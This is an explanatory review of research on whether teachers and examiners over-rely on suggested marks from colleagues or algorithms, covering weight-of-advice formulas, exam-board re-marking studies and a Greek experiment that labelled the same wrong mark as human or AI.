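# Grading recommendations from colleagues and from algorithms, and whether teachers over-rely on automated marks

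## Suggested marks, fair marks and what over-reliance means

Before a teacher or examiner gives written work its final mark, a colleague has often suggested one. Examination boards ask senior examiners to review scripts that a colleague has marked, and schools ask one teacher to check another's grades. Scoring engines such as e-rater and IntelliMetric now suggest marks too, as do general chatbots when a teacher pastes in a pupil's work. The teacher or examiner may keep the suggested mark or change it before entering the final one.

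The teacher is expected to catch errors in the proposed mark. Whether she does depends on how far the mark sways her, and perhaps also on whether she believes a person or a machine produced it. Researchers have mostly studied these two influences separately, and often outside schools. The one direct test with teachers is in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a wrong mark, attributing it to a colleague for some and to an algorithm for others.

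A *suggested mark* is a mark proposed by a colleague or an algorithm that the teacher sees before she decides. The *fair mark* is the mark that a study treats as correct for that piece of work. A suggested mark below the fair mark is a *harsh error*, and one above it is a *lenient error*. For example, a suggestion of 5 out of 10 is harsh by three marks if the fair mark is 8, and lenient by three if the fair mark is 2. The *source label* is what the teacher is told about who or what produced the suggestion, which may be false in an experiment.

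Examination boards call a second marking of a script a *sighted review* if the second examiner sees the original marks and annotations, and a *clean re-mark* (some boards say blind re-mark) if the examiner works from a copy without them. A clean re-mark is the closest equivalent in ordinary examining to a mark given without any suggestion. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), from Ofqual, the regulator of examinations in England, compares the two procedures.

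### Four things that are easy to confuse

If the suggested mark is 5 and the teacher enters 5, the agreement alone reveals very little about whether she relied on the suggestion, since she may have read the script and arrived at 5 on her own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows an AI's recommendation, given that it differs from her own. When the two are the same, reliance is undefined.

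Agreement rates are also a poor guide to the quality of the result. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. In marking, this could mean three pass-or-fail decisions, one of them with a wrong suggestion. Two teachers could each accept two of the three suggestions and get different results. One who overrides only the wrong suggestion gets all three decisions right, while one who overrides a correct suggestion and accepts the wrong one gets only one right.

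*Anchoring* is the influence of a number someone has already seen on their later judgement, whatever the number's source. A teacher who would have given a 7 but gives a 6 because she saw a suggested 5 is anchored, even though she does not agree with the suggestion. Anchoring is not always harmful. In this case, the suggestion has moved her to the fair mark if the work deserves a 6.

*Over-reliance* means following a suggested mark more than its accuracy warrants, and *under-reliance* means following it less than its accuracy warrants. Much of the literature uses a cruder test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that nobody can apply it until the right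 answer is known. Someone who is historically right 60% of the time should, when unsure, follow an AI adviser that is right 99.999% of the time, yet under the outcome-graded test she counts as over-relying on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. The paper prefers a strategy-graded standard, under which a person relies appropriately if she follows the adviser whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. The definitions at the start of this paragraph are also strategy-graded, because they depend on what the mark's accuracy warrants.

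What a teacher can expect depends on what she can check. The same paper gives the example of a maze, where a person who would need minutes to find the exit can tell at a glance whether a path already drawn leads there. A teacher who could check a suggested mark against the script in a few seconds has little excuse for accepting a wrong one, even if the source has a good record.

Guo and colleagues distinguish how often people rely on an algorithm from how well they choose when to rely on it, a difference that the outcome-graded test blurs. Imagine a hundred scripts on which teacher and algorithm disagree, with the algorithm closer to the fair mark on thirty. A teacher who adopts the algorithm's mark on thirty scripts has the right level of reliance. If she picks the wrong thirty, she marks badly because she can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, and a warning to trust the algorithm less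 would not help her. They argue that treating the wrong level of reliance and poor discrimination as one fault has produced contradictory readings of the same experiments. The same team can seem to under-rely on its AI because it does worse than the AI alone, and to over-rely on it because it accepted wrong recommendations.

Teachers may also rely on a suggestion more, or less, because a machine made it. *Algorithm appreciation* is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, and *algorithm aversion* is giving it less. Both terms compare sources, so finding either one does not establish whether teachers over-rely. For example, teachers might be right to move their mark a fifth of the way towards a suggestion. If they move it a tenth of the way towards a colleague's suggestion and a fifth of the way towards an algorithm's, they show algorithm appreciation but give the algorithm's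 suggestion the right weight. If they move it three fifths of the way towards either, they over-rely on both and the source makes no difference. *Automation bias*, accepting a machine's output with too little checking, does not involve a comparison with a human adviser.

### Measuring distance and movement

Goulas and colleagues measure how far the final mark lies from the fair one, and they call the result the grading fairness gap. Shortened to *grading gap*, it is

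grading gap = |final mark − fair mark|

With a fair mark of 8, final marks of 6 and 10 both give a gap of 2. The absolute value ignores whether a mark is too high or too low, which is sensible when accuracy is the concern. But if half of a group gives 7 and half gives 9 to work that deserves 8, the average mark is right and the average gap is still 1. Ordinary variation in marks is enough to keep the average gap above zero, so a positive gap does not show that a suggestion moved anyone's mark away from the fair one. A difference in gap between two comparable groups is better evidence of that.

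Psychologists who study advice measure movement instead. They ask a person for an estimate, show her someone else's, and invite her to revise. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance that she travels:

weight of advice = (final mark − first mark) / (suggested mark − first mark)

If a teacher first gives a 7, sees a suggested mark of 5 and settles on 6, the weight she gives the suggestion is (6 − 7) / (5 − 7) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the suggestion, and 1 means she adopted it.

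The ratio is undefined when the two marks are equal and can take extreme values when they are close. If the first mark is 6 and the suggestion is 5, a final mark of 4 gives a weight of 2, and a final mark of 7 gives −1. Researchers therefore trim the data. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops every round in which the advice and first estimate are fewer than five units apart and limits the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. Its main estimate fits a single weight to all the rounds, so rounds with large gaps count for more. A ten-point marking scale would need a smaller cut-off, and trimming always hides the people who moved away from the advice or overshot it. A mean weight of 0.5 can come from teachers who all go halfway or from an even split between teachers who adopt the suggestion outright and teachers who ignore it. A weight measured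 with small disagreements may not hold for large ones. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that the weight people give to advice varies with its distance from their first estimate in a more complicated way than earlier work had supposed.

Where a study collects no first mark, the weight can be estimated from the gap only by assuming that every teacher would have reached the fair mark unaided. The weight, which is the share of the way teachers move from the fair mark towards the suggestion, is then the gap divided by the size of the suggestion's error. A gap of 1.5 on a suggestion three marks off would then mean a weight of 0.5. If some teachers would have missed the fair mark anyway, the calculation wrongly attributes their misses to the suggestion.

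### How far a careful marker should move

To call a weight too high, one needs to know the right one. Let the teacher's first mark equal the fair mark plus an error with standard deviation *a*, and let the suggested mark equal the fair mark plus an error with standard deviation *b*. Assume for now that neither mark is biased and that the two errors are independent. If she gives the suggestion a weight *w*, her final mark is (1 − *w*) × first mark + *w* × suggested mark, and its error has variance

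(1 − *w*)²*a*² + *w*²*b*²

This is smallest where its slope in *w* is zero, that is, where (1 − *w*)*a*² = *wb*². Solving for *w* gives

*w* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

The best weight on the suggestion is the teacher's error variance divided by the sum of her error variance and the suggestion's. Suppose her variance is 1 and the suggestion's is 4, so its typical error is twice hers. The best weight is then 0.2, so a first mark of 7 with a suggestion of 5 should become 6.6.

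Her error variance then falls from 1 to 0.8, a modest gain from a source much less accurate than she is. If she goes halfway instead, the variance rises to 1.25, and she would have marked better without the suggestion. The break-even weight in this example is 0.4, so between 0.2 and 0.4 she over-relies on the suggestion but is still more accurate than she would have been alone. If teachers mark more accurately with AI assistance than without it in an experiment, that therefore does not rule out over-reliance.

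If the two marks are equally accurate, the formula gives 0.5. People usually give human advisers less weight than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and finds that people moved 37% of the way towards advisers described in neutral terms, 32% towards advisers described as poor and 48% towards advisers described as good. An early study, *Receiving other people's advice*, had already found that people put more weight on their own opinions. People therefore usually under-rely on advice from an equal, so we can't assume that teachers will accept any mark they see. In the meta-analysis, information about the adviser's quality was the only characteristic that predicted the weight independently of the others, and a source label is information of that kind.

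According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work on the subject, Bates and Granger proposed this calculation in 1969 for pairs of forecasts. The review also notes that the error variances and covariances are usually unknown, so the forecaster has to estimate them. This is harder for a teacher, who seldom learns what the fair mark was and so has no record of her own errors, let alone the algorithm's.

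If a teacher knows that an algorithm marks one point too low on average, she should add the point back before weighing the suggestion. If she cannot correct for this bias, the denominator also includes the square of the bias, and the best weight in the example drops from 0.2 to 1 / (1 + 4 + 1), or about 0.17.

Independence is the shakiest assumption. Teacher and algorithm read the same script, often with the same mark scheme beside it, and a muddled sentence or an ambiguous criterion may push both in the same direction. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the best weight becomes

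*w* = (*a*² − *rab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*)

With the same variances of 1 and 4, the first mark of 7 and the suggestion of 5, the numbers run as follows.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight | Final mark at that weight | Error variance at that weight | Error variance if she uses 0.2 regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 6.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
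| 0.50 | 0 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 7.50 | 0.88 | 1.28 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the suggestion adds no information to the teacher's own mark. Above 0.5, its error behaves like a magnified copy of hers, so in theory she should move her mark away from the suggestion, though hardly anyone could know the correlation well enough to try. When the suggestion is the more accurate of the two marks, correlation instead raises the suggestion's best weight. With the variances swapped, that weight rises from 0.8 at no correlation to 1 at a correlation of 0.5.

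The last column shows what happens when a teacher treats the suggestion as a fresh opinion although it partly repeats evidence the teacher has already used. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect and build a general theory around it. They define the benefit of AI advice as the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge minus a penalty for using it badly. In the independent case above, the suggestion is worth 0.2 (the fall in variance from 1 to 0.8), but a teacher who moves halfway towards it incurs a penalty of 0.45 and ends up worse off by 0.25. In a range of cases in their model, informative advice makes decisions worse because the person counts the shared evidence twice. In their medical example, a doctor does not realise that the AI's recommendation already takes the key test results into account,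 and adds them in again.

Correlation neglect pushes people to give the weaker source too much weight, but they may also trust a source too much or too little. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) therefore treats correlation neglect and trust as separate quantities. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which radiologists underweighted AI predictions and also neglected the overlap between those predictions and what they already knew.

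*A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (Yee, 2007) works out the weights for three estimates of a company's value and shows that an exact estimate gets all the weight. (Its formulas have plus signs on the correlation where the one above has minus signs, because Yee defines one of the errors with the opposite sign.) Similarly, setting *a* = 0 in either formula here gives *w* = 0. When a teacher can read the fair mark off the page, the right weight on any suggestion is therefore zero, regardless of who made it and how reliable they usually are. In the Greek experiment, Goulas and colleagues gave teachers a list in which every part of the pupil's answer was already labelled correct or incorrect. Under those conditions, any movement towards the wrong mark is over-reliance, and showing this doesn't require estimating a variance.

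### What each comparison can establish

In a *label comparison*, teachers see the same script with the same suggested mark, labelled at random as coming from a colleague or an algorithm. Any systematic difference between the groups must come from the label. Researchers have also used this method in medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and some of it carried an AI label. The method isolates the effect of the source, but it cannot reveal any influence that the two labels share. The difference would be zero whether teachers ignored both sources or copied both slavishly.

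To find the shared pull, a researcher needs a group that sees no suggestion. If teachers who see a 5 give 6.2 on average and teachers who see nothing give 7, then seeing the 5 has lowered the average mark by 0.8. This is anchoring in the broad sense defined above, and some of it may be reasonable, since an informative suggestion deserves some weight. To isolate the unreasonable part, the researcher has to suggest a number that is worthless as evidence, or wrong in a way that the teacher could see for herself. Alternatively, the researcher can show some teachers a 5 and others an 8 on the same script, then divide the difference between their average final marks by three, the gap between the suggestions. This estimates the weight on the suggestion without asking anyone for a first mark, which helps if teachers who have committed to a number tend to defend it.

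A study can detect under-reliance only if some of the suggested marks are correct. If they are all wrong, a teacher who rejects every one unread does as well as a colleague who checks each one carefully. Correct suggestions show the difference between them on scripts that are hard to mark, where the first teacher misses help that the second one uses. The proportion of correct suggestions also matters, because teachers who notice that most are wrong will probably stop following them, and their behaviour is then weak evidence of how teachers would use a tool that is usually right.

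The Greek experiment varied only the label and the direction of the error. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, and all the suggested marks were wrong. The experiment can therefore show whether the label changes the grading gap, but not how large the gap would have been without a suggested mark, or whether the teachers would reject a correct mark from an algorithm.

### Where the fair mark comes from

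All of this depends on a fair mark, which researchers have set in different ways. The most transparent is a *checklist total*. If four of five equally weighted elements are correct, the work deserves 8 out of 10. The total is exact only for someone who accepts the checklist. A teacher who gives half credit for a near miss, or who thinks one element matters more than the rest, will give marks that differ from the total without having deferred to anyone. Goulas and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating their analysis with the fair mark moved by one point. They also concede that a checklist makes the correct grade easy to infer, which is seldom true of an essay.

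Judging a mark instead by a *later outcome*, such as the pupil's result in the next course, has a flaw. *In Search of Verifiability* illustrates it with two identical loan applications. The AI makes the same recommendation on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, though nothing on paper distinguished them. Likewise, two pupils who hand in equally good essays may do very differently a year later, for reasons no marker could have found in the essays. Outcomes are harder still to use in schools because the mark itself may affect what the pupil does next.

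For extended writing, the usual standard is the *mean of many markers*. Classical test theory defines a candidate's true score as the average over an infinite number of independent measurements, and Ofqual estimated it for each script by averaging the clean re-marks of several examiners. Averaging largely cancels the markers' independent errors but not the errors they share, which is why Yaniv et al. (2012) say that average judgements converge on the truth if the bias is small or zero. If every examiner on a panel reads a criterion too strictly, the panel's mean is too low, and a more lenient outsider who gave the right mark would be counted as wrong. A smaller problem is that a mark included in the average lies closer to it than an equally good mark from outside, so a study should not judge marks against an average that includes them.

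A single number is also a doubtful target. Examination boards work with a *tolerance*, a range within which two equally skilled examiners may legitimately differ over the same script. When Ofqual asked 31 examiners why pairs of markers had disagreed, the reason they most often described as frequent was that the two had read a phrase differently and so disagreed about what the candidate probably meant. A one-mark gap on such a script may not be an error. Agreement is ambiguous too, because when a second examiner has seen the first mark and gives a similar one, the two may have found the fair mark, they may share a misreading, or the second may have stayed close to the first mark.

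## What examiners do when they can see a colleague's mark

A senior examiner's check on a colleague's marking is of little use if she mostly repeats the mark already on the page. Researchers have tested for this by giving senior examiners some scripts with the first marks visible and others with those marks removed, then comparing how far the second marks differ from the first in each group.

In an experiment Murphy ran in 1979, two senior examiners re-marked 100 scripts that still carried the original marks and comments, and 100 without them. Ofqual reports that the new marks correlated with the originals at 0.94 when the examiners could see the original marks and at 0.87 when they could not. The average absolute difference between the new and original marks was 2.74 when the originals were visible and 5.51 when they were not.

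Carmen Vidal Rodeiro ran a more detailed version, described in Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2007). She took 200 Classical Greek scripts, marked out of 60, and 200 English scripts, marked out of 40, from the GCSE exams that pupils in England sit at about 16. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each marked 100 scripts sighted and 100 clean, so together they covered all 200 both ways. Two assistant examiners also marked clean copies.

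In Classical Greek, the senior examiners' marks differed from the originals by an average of 0.67 on sighted scripts and 1.97 on clean ones, and the assistants' marks differed by 2.16 on clean scripts. In English, where the paper left more to the examiner's judgement, the senior examiners' marks differed by 1.84 on sighted scripts and 5.64 on clean ones, and the assistants' by 4.49 on clean scripts. The senior examiners gave exactly the original mark on 36% of the sighted English scripts and 3% of the clean ones. They don't seem to have saved any effort by copying, since examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the original marks.

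Other studies also suggest that seeing a colleague's mark draws examiners towards it. Ofqual cites Meadows and Baird (2005), who found larger differences between marks when senior examiners marked clean photocopies, and Fearnley (2005), who found that double marking was slightly more reliable when the second marker worked from a clean script. Billington (2012), who studied how boards monitor assistant examiners, found that senior examiners who could see an assistant's marks appeared to overestimate the assistant's accuracy. In *Are Moderators Moderate?*, Garry, McCool and O'Neill (2005) found that a moderator of university politics exams changes the first grade by less than two independent markers differ from each other.

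### How strong the pull is

These distances also give a rough estimate of the weight of advice, *w*. Suppose an examiner would have given a script 12, sees a colleague's 8, and moves a share *w* of the way towards it. The distance between their marks shrinks from 4 to 4 × (1 − *w*). Dividing the average sighted distance by the average clean distance therefore gives 1 − *w*.

| Senior examiners' marks | Clean distance | Sighted distance | Implied weight on the first mark |
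|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy, unnamed exam | 5.51 | 2.74 | 0.50 |
| Vidal Rodeiro, Classical Greek | 1.97 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Vidal Rodeiro, English | 5.64 | 1.84 | 0.67 |

The calculation assumes that an examiner's clean marks are the ones she would have given if she had not seen her colleague's mark, and it ignores any new random variation in the sighted marks. Even so, the weights are well above those in advice experiments, where people move 37% of the way towards the estimate of an adviser described in neutral terms. This may be partly because people in those experiments commit to a first estimate before they see the advice, whereas a sighted examiner does not.

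The average English marks support the same conclusion. The original examiners gave the 200 scripts an average of 22.08. The senior examiners gave them an average of 25.31 when marking clean copies, but only 22.73 when they could see the original marks. Seeing those marks closed 2.58 of the 3.23-mark gap, which implies a weight of 0.80 on the original marks. Vidal Rodeiro had asked the senior examiners to follow the same marking instructions as the original examiners, so an order to leave defensible marks alone can't explain the change.

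### Why closer agreement does not prove over-reliance

Murphy's weight of 0.50 is the best possible weight when two markers are equally accurate and their errors are independent. A second examiner who made ideal use of a colleague's mark would then halve the distance between them, as Murphy's examiners did. A weight of two thirds is harder to defend this way, particularly for senior examiners, who ought to be more accurate than the people they check. But they could also see the first examiner's comments, which can contain information that the mark does not.

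Vidal Rodeiro sets out both interpretations. Examiners may be unable to ignore an earlier judgement however hard they try, or they may see why the first examiner gave the mark and agree with a point they would otherwise have missed. She also cites Wilmut's (1984) worry that a second examiner who is guided by the first examiner's annotations is more likely to miss something important that the first examiner overlooked.

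Her correlations offer a partial test, although she does not use them for this purpose. The assistants marked clean copies, so their marks are a third opinion. In English, the assistants' marks correlated at 0.70 with the original marks, 0.68 with the senior examiners' clean marks and 0.74 with their sighted marks. The sighted marks predicted the independent opinion best, as one would expect if the senior examiners had combined two sources of information. The order is the same in Classical Greek, though the three figures are almost equal. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the differences are small. Correlations also don't measure severity, so they can't settle whether the senior examiners were right to give up their extra three marks.

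Sometimes a second marker agrees with the first because her job is to accept any justifiable mark. Durham University's *Moderation Examples* describes a moderator, Anne, who would have given several essays a different mark but changes nothing because she recognises that the first marks are fully justifiable. Someone who measured only the distance between her marks and the first marker's would find perfect agreement and might take it for anchoring. Garry and colleagues conclude from the smaller differences between moderators' grades and first grades that independent marking is more objective and reliable than moderation. The smaller differences do show that the moderators' grades were not independent of the first ones, but whether those grades were worse depends on what the fair mark was.

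### Ofqual's test of four procedures

Ofqual did estimate the fair mark. In England, a school that doubts a candidate's result can ask the exam board to review it. In 2015 the boards used sighted review, in which the reviewer sees the first examiner's mark. Reviewers were supposed to change a mark only if the first examiner had misapplied the mark scheme. Some head teachers complained that reviewers rubber-stamped the original mark. Others worried that reviewers made too many small changes, replacing one legitimate mark with another.

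Ofqual recruited 32 senior examiners from three exam units, each run by a different board. One unit mixed objective, short and extended questions, one consisted mainly of short answers, and one had only medium and extended answers. The 280 scripts had all been through a real review in 2014. The examiners worked under four procedures:

- sighted review, as the boards then practised it;
- sighted review with a tolerance, in which the researchers kept the original mark unless the reviewer's mark differed from it by more than two marks (or three, in a second version);
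- a single clean re-mark;
- a double clean re-mark with resolution, in which two examiners marked clean copies and settled any differences by telephone.

The estimated true score was the mean of a script's clean re-marks. Judging by the numbers of examiners and scripts, each script had about eight of these in two of the units and twelve in the third.

The original marks matched the true score for 18% of scripts and were within two marks of it for 74%. Double clean marking with resolution did best, matching the true score for 28% and coming within two marks for 86%. Sighted review came second, 5 to 6 percentage points behind at distances of up to four marks from the true score, which would put it at about 80% within two marks. The single clean re-mark did less well than sighted review and was roughly level with review plus tolerance. Ofqual also describes it as "just behind" sighted review,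 so the difference is probably small. In the unit with only medium and extended answers, the single clean re-mark did worst of the four procedures.

Examiners who could see a colleague's mark came closer to the true score than those who could not, even though they also stayed closer to the colleague's mark. Seeing the first mark probably protected them from their own mistakes. When pairs of examiners explained their disagreements, the cause most of them had encountered at least sometimes was that one examiner had overlooked something that deserved credit. One examiner preferred to see the original marks when reviewing because they gave her confidence that she had not missed anything the first marker had seen.

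The tolerance kept the original mark whenever the reviewer wanted only a small change. In the mixed unit, a tolerance of two marks raised the share of scripts that kept their mark from 20% to 74%, and a tolerance of three raised it to 87%. Accuracy fell, and it fell further with the wider tolerance, so the reviewers' small changes must have been improvements on average. Results were better when examiners saw the first mark and made up their own minds than under the clean re-mark, which gave that mark no weight, or the tolerance, which gave it nearly full weight.

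The reviewers changed most of the marks they saw. They left only 21% to 31% unchanged, depending on the unit, while re-markers working from clean scripts arrived at the original mark on 12% to 23% of scripts. The difference is surprisingly small given how the reviewers described their work. Of the 31 who answered a questionnaire, 28 agreed that they leave a mark alone if they can justify it, and 17 agreed that they are mainly looking to confirm the original marks. In the short-answer unit, one script's original mark was about 44 too low, and the spread of the reviewers' changes implies that most or all of those who reviewed it caught the error.

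These reviewers may have changed marks more freely than reviewers usually do. They lowered the mark on 38%, 31% and 25% of scripts in the three units, whereas other examiners who reviewed the same scripts in real reviews in 2014 lowered it on 23%, 18% and 19%. The share of marks raised hardly differed. Ofqual suggests either that examiners are reluctant to take marks away when a candidate's real result is at stake, or that marking on paper months later made the study's reviewers stricter. If the first explanation is right, a real review is more likely to leave a colleague's lenient error uncorrected than a harsh one, and anchoring would have little to do with it.

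### Which procedure the true score favours

Each single clean re-mark had an advantage, because it was part of the average that Ofqual judged it by. The size of the advantage depends on the number of marks in the average. Suppose that clean marks on a script have independent errors with variance *s*², and that the benchmark is the mean of *n* of them. The variance of the distance between a mark and the benchmark is then

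*s*²(1 + 1/*n*) for an equally good mark from outside the average

*s*²(1 − 1/*n*) for a mark that is part of it

With eight marks in the average, the typical distance is 1.06*s* for a mark left out of it and 0.94*s* for a mark included in it, so the single clean re-mark looks about 12% closer to the truth than an equally accurate sighted mark. With twelve marks the advantage is 8%. Sighted review still came out ahead, so the finding that it beats a single clean re-mark looks fairly safe, and its real lead may be larger than Ofqual measured.

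Sighted review's second place behind double clean marking is less secure. In double clean marking, two examiners settled a final mark by telephone, and their original marks were both included in the benchmark average. If their agreed mark is treated as the mean of those two, its difference from an average of *n* marks has variance *s*²(1/2 − 1/*n*), compared with *s*²(1/2 + 1/*n*) for two examiners whose marks were not included. The standard deviation is therefore 23% smaller with eight marks and 15% smaller with twelve. Assuming normally distributed errors, removing this advantage would reduce the share of scripts within two marks of the benchmark from 86% to about 75% or 79%, which is no better than sighted review. The calculation is crude, since examiners who discuss a script do more than average their marks, but the benchmark could account for all of double clean marking's lead of 5 or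 6 points.

Other influences favoured sighted review. The same examiners did both the sighted and the clean marking, so a reviewer's personal habits also affected the true score, which partly offset the disadvantage to sighted review. They also did the sighted marking first, so they had already seen some of the scripts with the original marks on them. Ofqual thought they were unlikely to remember those marks among so many scripts, but if some did, their clean marks would lean towards the originals, and so would the true score based on them.

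Errors that the clean markers share are a more awkward problem. In the unit with medium and extended answers, clean re-marking did not change the average mark, while sighted reviewers raised it by 0.85. Perhaps the annotations helped reviewers find credit that clean markers tended to miss, in which case the benchmark is too low and makes good marks look like errors. Or perhaps the reviewers were generous because they knew that a school had queried the result. Averaging the clean marks does not show which explanation is right.

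### What is known about schoolteachers

Examiners have a detailed mark scheme and training in how to apply it, and they do not know the candidates. A teacher grading her own pupils may have none of these advantages, and there is little direct evidence of how she responds to a colleague's grade. Tobisch and Dresel (2016) briefly describe the closest experiment, by Dünnebier, Gräsel and Krolak-Schwerdt (2009), in *Herkunftsbezogene Disparitäten bei Lehrkrafturteilen*, a chapter on bias in teachers' judgements. The experiment varied what teachers were told in advance about a pupil's performance, and the teachers' own assessments moved towards what they had been told. Tobisch and Dresel mention only prior information about performance, which may not have been a colleague's grade, and they do not give the size of the effect.

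Schmidt, Bohrer and Merk (2022), in *Two Studies, one Result*, cite the same experiment as evidence that expertise does not necessarily prevent anchoring. They found anchoring among student teachers in their own two studies, but the numbers involved were the sample sizes of research studies, not marks.

General research on anchoring gives some idea of when a visible mark will have a strong influence. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered set of experiments with 1,968 participants, found that extreme anchors and a heavy mental load increased the anchoring effect. The effect was weaker when anchors were less informative or when people felt they knew the subject. Because a colleague's mark is informative and teachers with many scripts to mark are busy, one would expect a strong effect. But the script whose mark was wrong by 44 suggests that an extreme mark has little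 influence on someone who can check it against the script.

### Double marking as a safeguard

The obvious way to stop a second marker from following the first is to hide the first mark until she has given her own. This is double marking in the strict sense, in which two examiners assess a script independently and the board combines their marks. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) finds strong support for it in studies from the 1940s to the 1980s. In one of them, four biology teachers marked 290 sets of essay answers, and the average correlation rose from 0.64 between individual teachers' marks to 0.84 between the averages of pairs. Lucas (1971) found that most of the gain comes from adding a second marker, and less from adding a third or fourth.

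Cox objected in 1967 that multiple marking was only a way to get the same mark every time. Sighted review faces a similar objection, that agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Two years later, Pilliner answered Cox by showing that his objection holds only where examiners are highly consistent with themselves but disagree strongly with one another. If they broadly agree, their combined mark fairly expresses the group's view and becomes more reliable as the group grows.

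Recent studies report much smaller gains. In Fearnley's study, the average of two examiners' marks was closer to a senior examiner's mark than one examiner's mark alone, but by less than one mark on average. Pairing examiners at random significantly improved agreement for at most a quarter of them and worsened it for one. Black analysed 512,224 marks from live GCSE and A level exams and also found improvements too small to change many grades. Ofqual's 2014 review suggests that the exams have changed since the early studies.

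Double marking takes a lot of extra examiner time for a gain of that size. England's exam boards handled about 16 million scripts in the summer of 2012 and already struggled to find enough examiners to mark each one once. In the 2015 study, the telephone discussions alone took about six minutes a script. When Ofqual asked the 31 examiners which procedure was best overall for the future, 14 chose sighted review, slightly fewer chose double clean marking, and nobody chose the single clean re-mark.

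According to Ofqual's 2014 review, Lamprianou suggested in 2004 that software could supply an independent second mark more cheaply. None of these exam studies tried this, and no examiner in them was told that a machine had produced the mark they saw. The studies measure how far examiners follow a human colleague, so they don't show whether examiners would have followed the same mark more or less if they had believed it came from an algorithm.

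## The Greek experiment that labelled wrong marks as AI or human

Goulas and colleagues tested whether that belief matters to teachers by attributing the same wrong mark to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system.

### What the teachers saw

The researchers invited teachers through official school e-mail lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. They included only regular day schools, excluding evening, vocational and special-education schools. The 1,339 teachers who took part had about 20 years' experience on average. Their mean age was 49, compared with 40 for Greek schoolteachers in general, and 8% had a doctorate, compared with roughly 2% of the profession.

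Each teacher first described herself and marked a sample exercise from her field, so the researchers could measure how lenient she was. A computer then assigned her at random to one of four groups and showed her an exercise in her own subject (mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek) with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list labelled each of the five elements of the pupil's answer as correct or incorrect. She entered her own mark from 0 to 10 before rating the source of the suggested mark on ability, fairness and three other qualities, so the rating questions could not influence her mark. Half the teachers finished the survey in 7.2 minutes or less.

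In two of the groups, four of the five elements were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was a harsh error. In the other two groups, only one element was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested 5 was a lenient error. Within each pair, one group read that a colleague had given the 5, and the other read that the grading system had given it.

Three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist helped to write the exercises. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-4o to grade exercises and concluded that their invented errors resembled ChatGPT-4o's.

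### The results

The researchers estimated the effect of the label separately for harsh and lenient errors, using the equation

grading gap = β₀ + β₁ × AI + subject + county + personal characteristics + error

where AI is 1 for teachers who saw the algorithm's label and 0 for the rest. β₁ is then the number of marks that the algorithm's label adds to the gap. The table gives their results, together with the raw differences and shares that follow from the means.

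| | Harsh error (fair mark 8) | Lenient error (fair mark 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Mean gap, colleague's label | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Mean gap, algorithm's label | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Raw difference | 0.200 | −0.117 |
| β₁, adjusted for subject and county (95% interval) | 0.264 (0.039 to 0.490) | −0.116 (−0.639 to 0.406) |
| β₁, also adjusted for personal characteristics (95% interval) | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |
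| Share of the three-mark error removed, colleague's label | 54% | 36% |
| Share of the three-mark error removed, algorithm's label | 47% | 40% |

Teachers who saw the harsh error gave marks further from the fair mark if they believed that an algorithm had made it (p = 0.003 in the fully adjusted estimate). For the lenient error, the gap was slightly smaller under the algorithm's label, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.685). The news site Silicon Canals noticed that some figures in the article's text differ slightly from those in its table, such as the text's 0.302 for the harsh effect and 1.942 for the lenient gap under the colleague's label. None of the discrepancies affects a conclusion.

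The harsh result held up when the researchers used a signed gap, in which marks above and below the fair mark can cancel out. It also held up when they dropped teachers who had gone past the fair mark, by giving the strong answer more than 8 or the weak one less than 2, and when they moved the fair mark by one point.

That last check supports the comparison between labels but is little help in judging how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. If the fair mark for the strong answer is 9, the gap grows by exactly one point for every teacher who gave 8 or less, whichever label she saw. The difference between the labels hardly changes, but the average gap under the colleague's label rises from about 1.4 to about 2.4.

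### Where the 22% comes from

Goulas and colleagues report that the algorithm's label made the gap 22% larger for harsh errors. This figure is the adjusted effect (0.300) divided by the average gap under the colleague's label (1.384). The raw difference (0.200) is about 14% of that gap.

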